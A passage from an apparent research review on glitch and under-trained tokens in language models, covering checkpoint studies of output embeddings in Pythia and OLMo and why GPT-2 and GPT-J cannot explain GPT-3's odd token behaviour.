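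GlitchPatch's high success rate depends on choosing the best of up to eight alternatives for each token. When Tang and colleagues replaced each token with the two pieces from which BPE had built it, they fixed only 38 to 44 percent of the tokens in the three models they tested. Some of the pieces may be glitch tokens themselves. In other cases, the string may be hard to spell or count however the tokenizer divides it.

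### Following tokens through training

Researchers could use checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to see whether a token's vector moves before or after the model learns to handle the token. Rumbelow and Watkins called this an obvious next step in 2023. Pythia and OLMo would suit this work well because their checkpoints and training data are both public, so researchers could find every occurrence of a rare token and test the checkpoints saved before and after it. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for under-trained tokens.

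He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, come close in method. They studied how output embeddings develop in three Pythia models and one OLMo model, using 32 checkpoints of each. If h is the final state and w a token's output vector, the token's logit changes between two checkpoints by

Δlogit = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from the change in the state, the second from the change in the output vector, and the third from both changes together. To isolate the second, He and colleagues took a final state from one checkpoint and scored it with another checkpoint's output table. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". With the same final state but the output table from the end of training, "are" scored higher.

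So the output vectors' positions alone can decide which of two words scores higher. He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output table. With a higher rate, the table developed earlier and the models' answers sooner matched what their final states already encoded, but they ran each setting only once. All these tests used common words and numbers. Swapping tables in the same way would also work for a rare token, and would show whether the model fails to output it because of its output vector or because of the final state.

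*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* also followed Pythia-12B through its training checkpoints and found that a few unusual coordinates gradually specialised in predicting frequent tokens. This links position to behaviour for frequent tokens, but does not show whether the same is true for rare ones.

### Why GPT-2 and GPT-J can't explain GPT-3

Watkins had no access to GPT-3's embedding table, so he tried to infer its geometry from the model's behaviour. He asked two GPT-3 models for typical definitions of glitch tokens. The answers included "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and a person outside a particular group for " guiActiveUn". These resembled GPT-J's definitions of artificial vectors, so he suggested that some glitch tokens might also be at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid.

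Such definitions don't indicate an unusual distance, because GPT-J gave them for most random points at ordinary distances and for an empty string. GPT-3 may have been giving a default answer about tokens it could not interpret, regardless of where their vectors were.

The weights of GPT-2 or GPT-J can't substitute for GPT-3's either. Each model learns its own vectors and layers, and the weird tokens' positions differ even between the two GPT-2 models. GPT-3 differs from GPT-2 and GPT-J in size and training data, and the version that produced most of the odd replies had also been trained to follow instructions.

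Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15 percent of GPT-3's many thousands of replies to their prompts contained the fragment " newcom", which GPT models can normally repeat without difficulty. They found no sign of this pattern in the smaller models GPT-2 and GPT-J. They wondered whether " newcom" had a privileged position in GPT-3's embedding space, but could not check because they did not have the model's embedding vectors.
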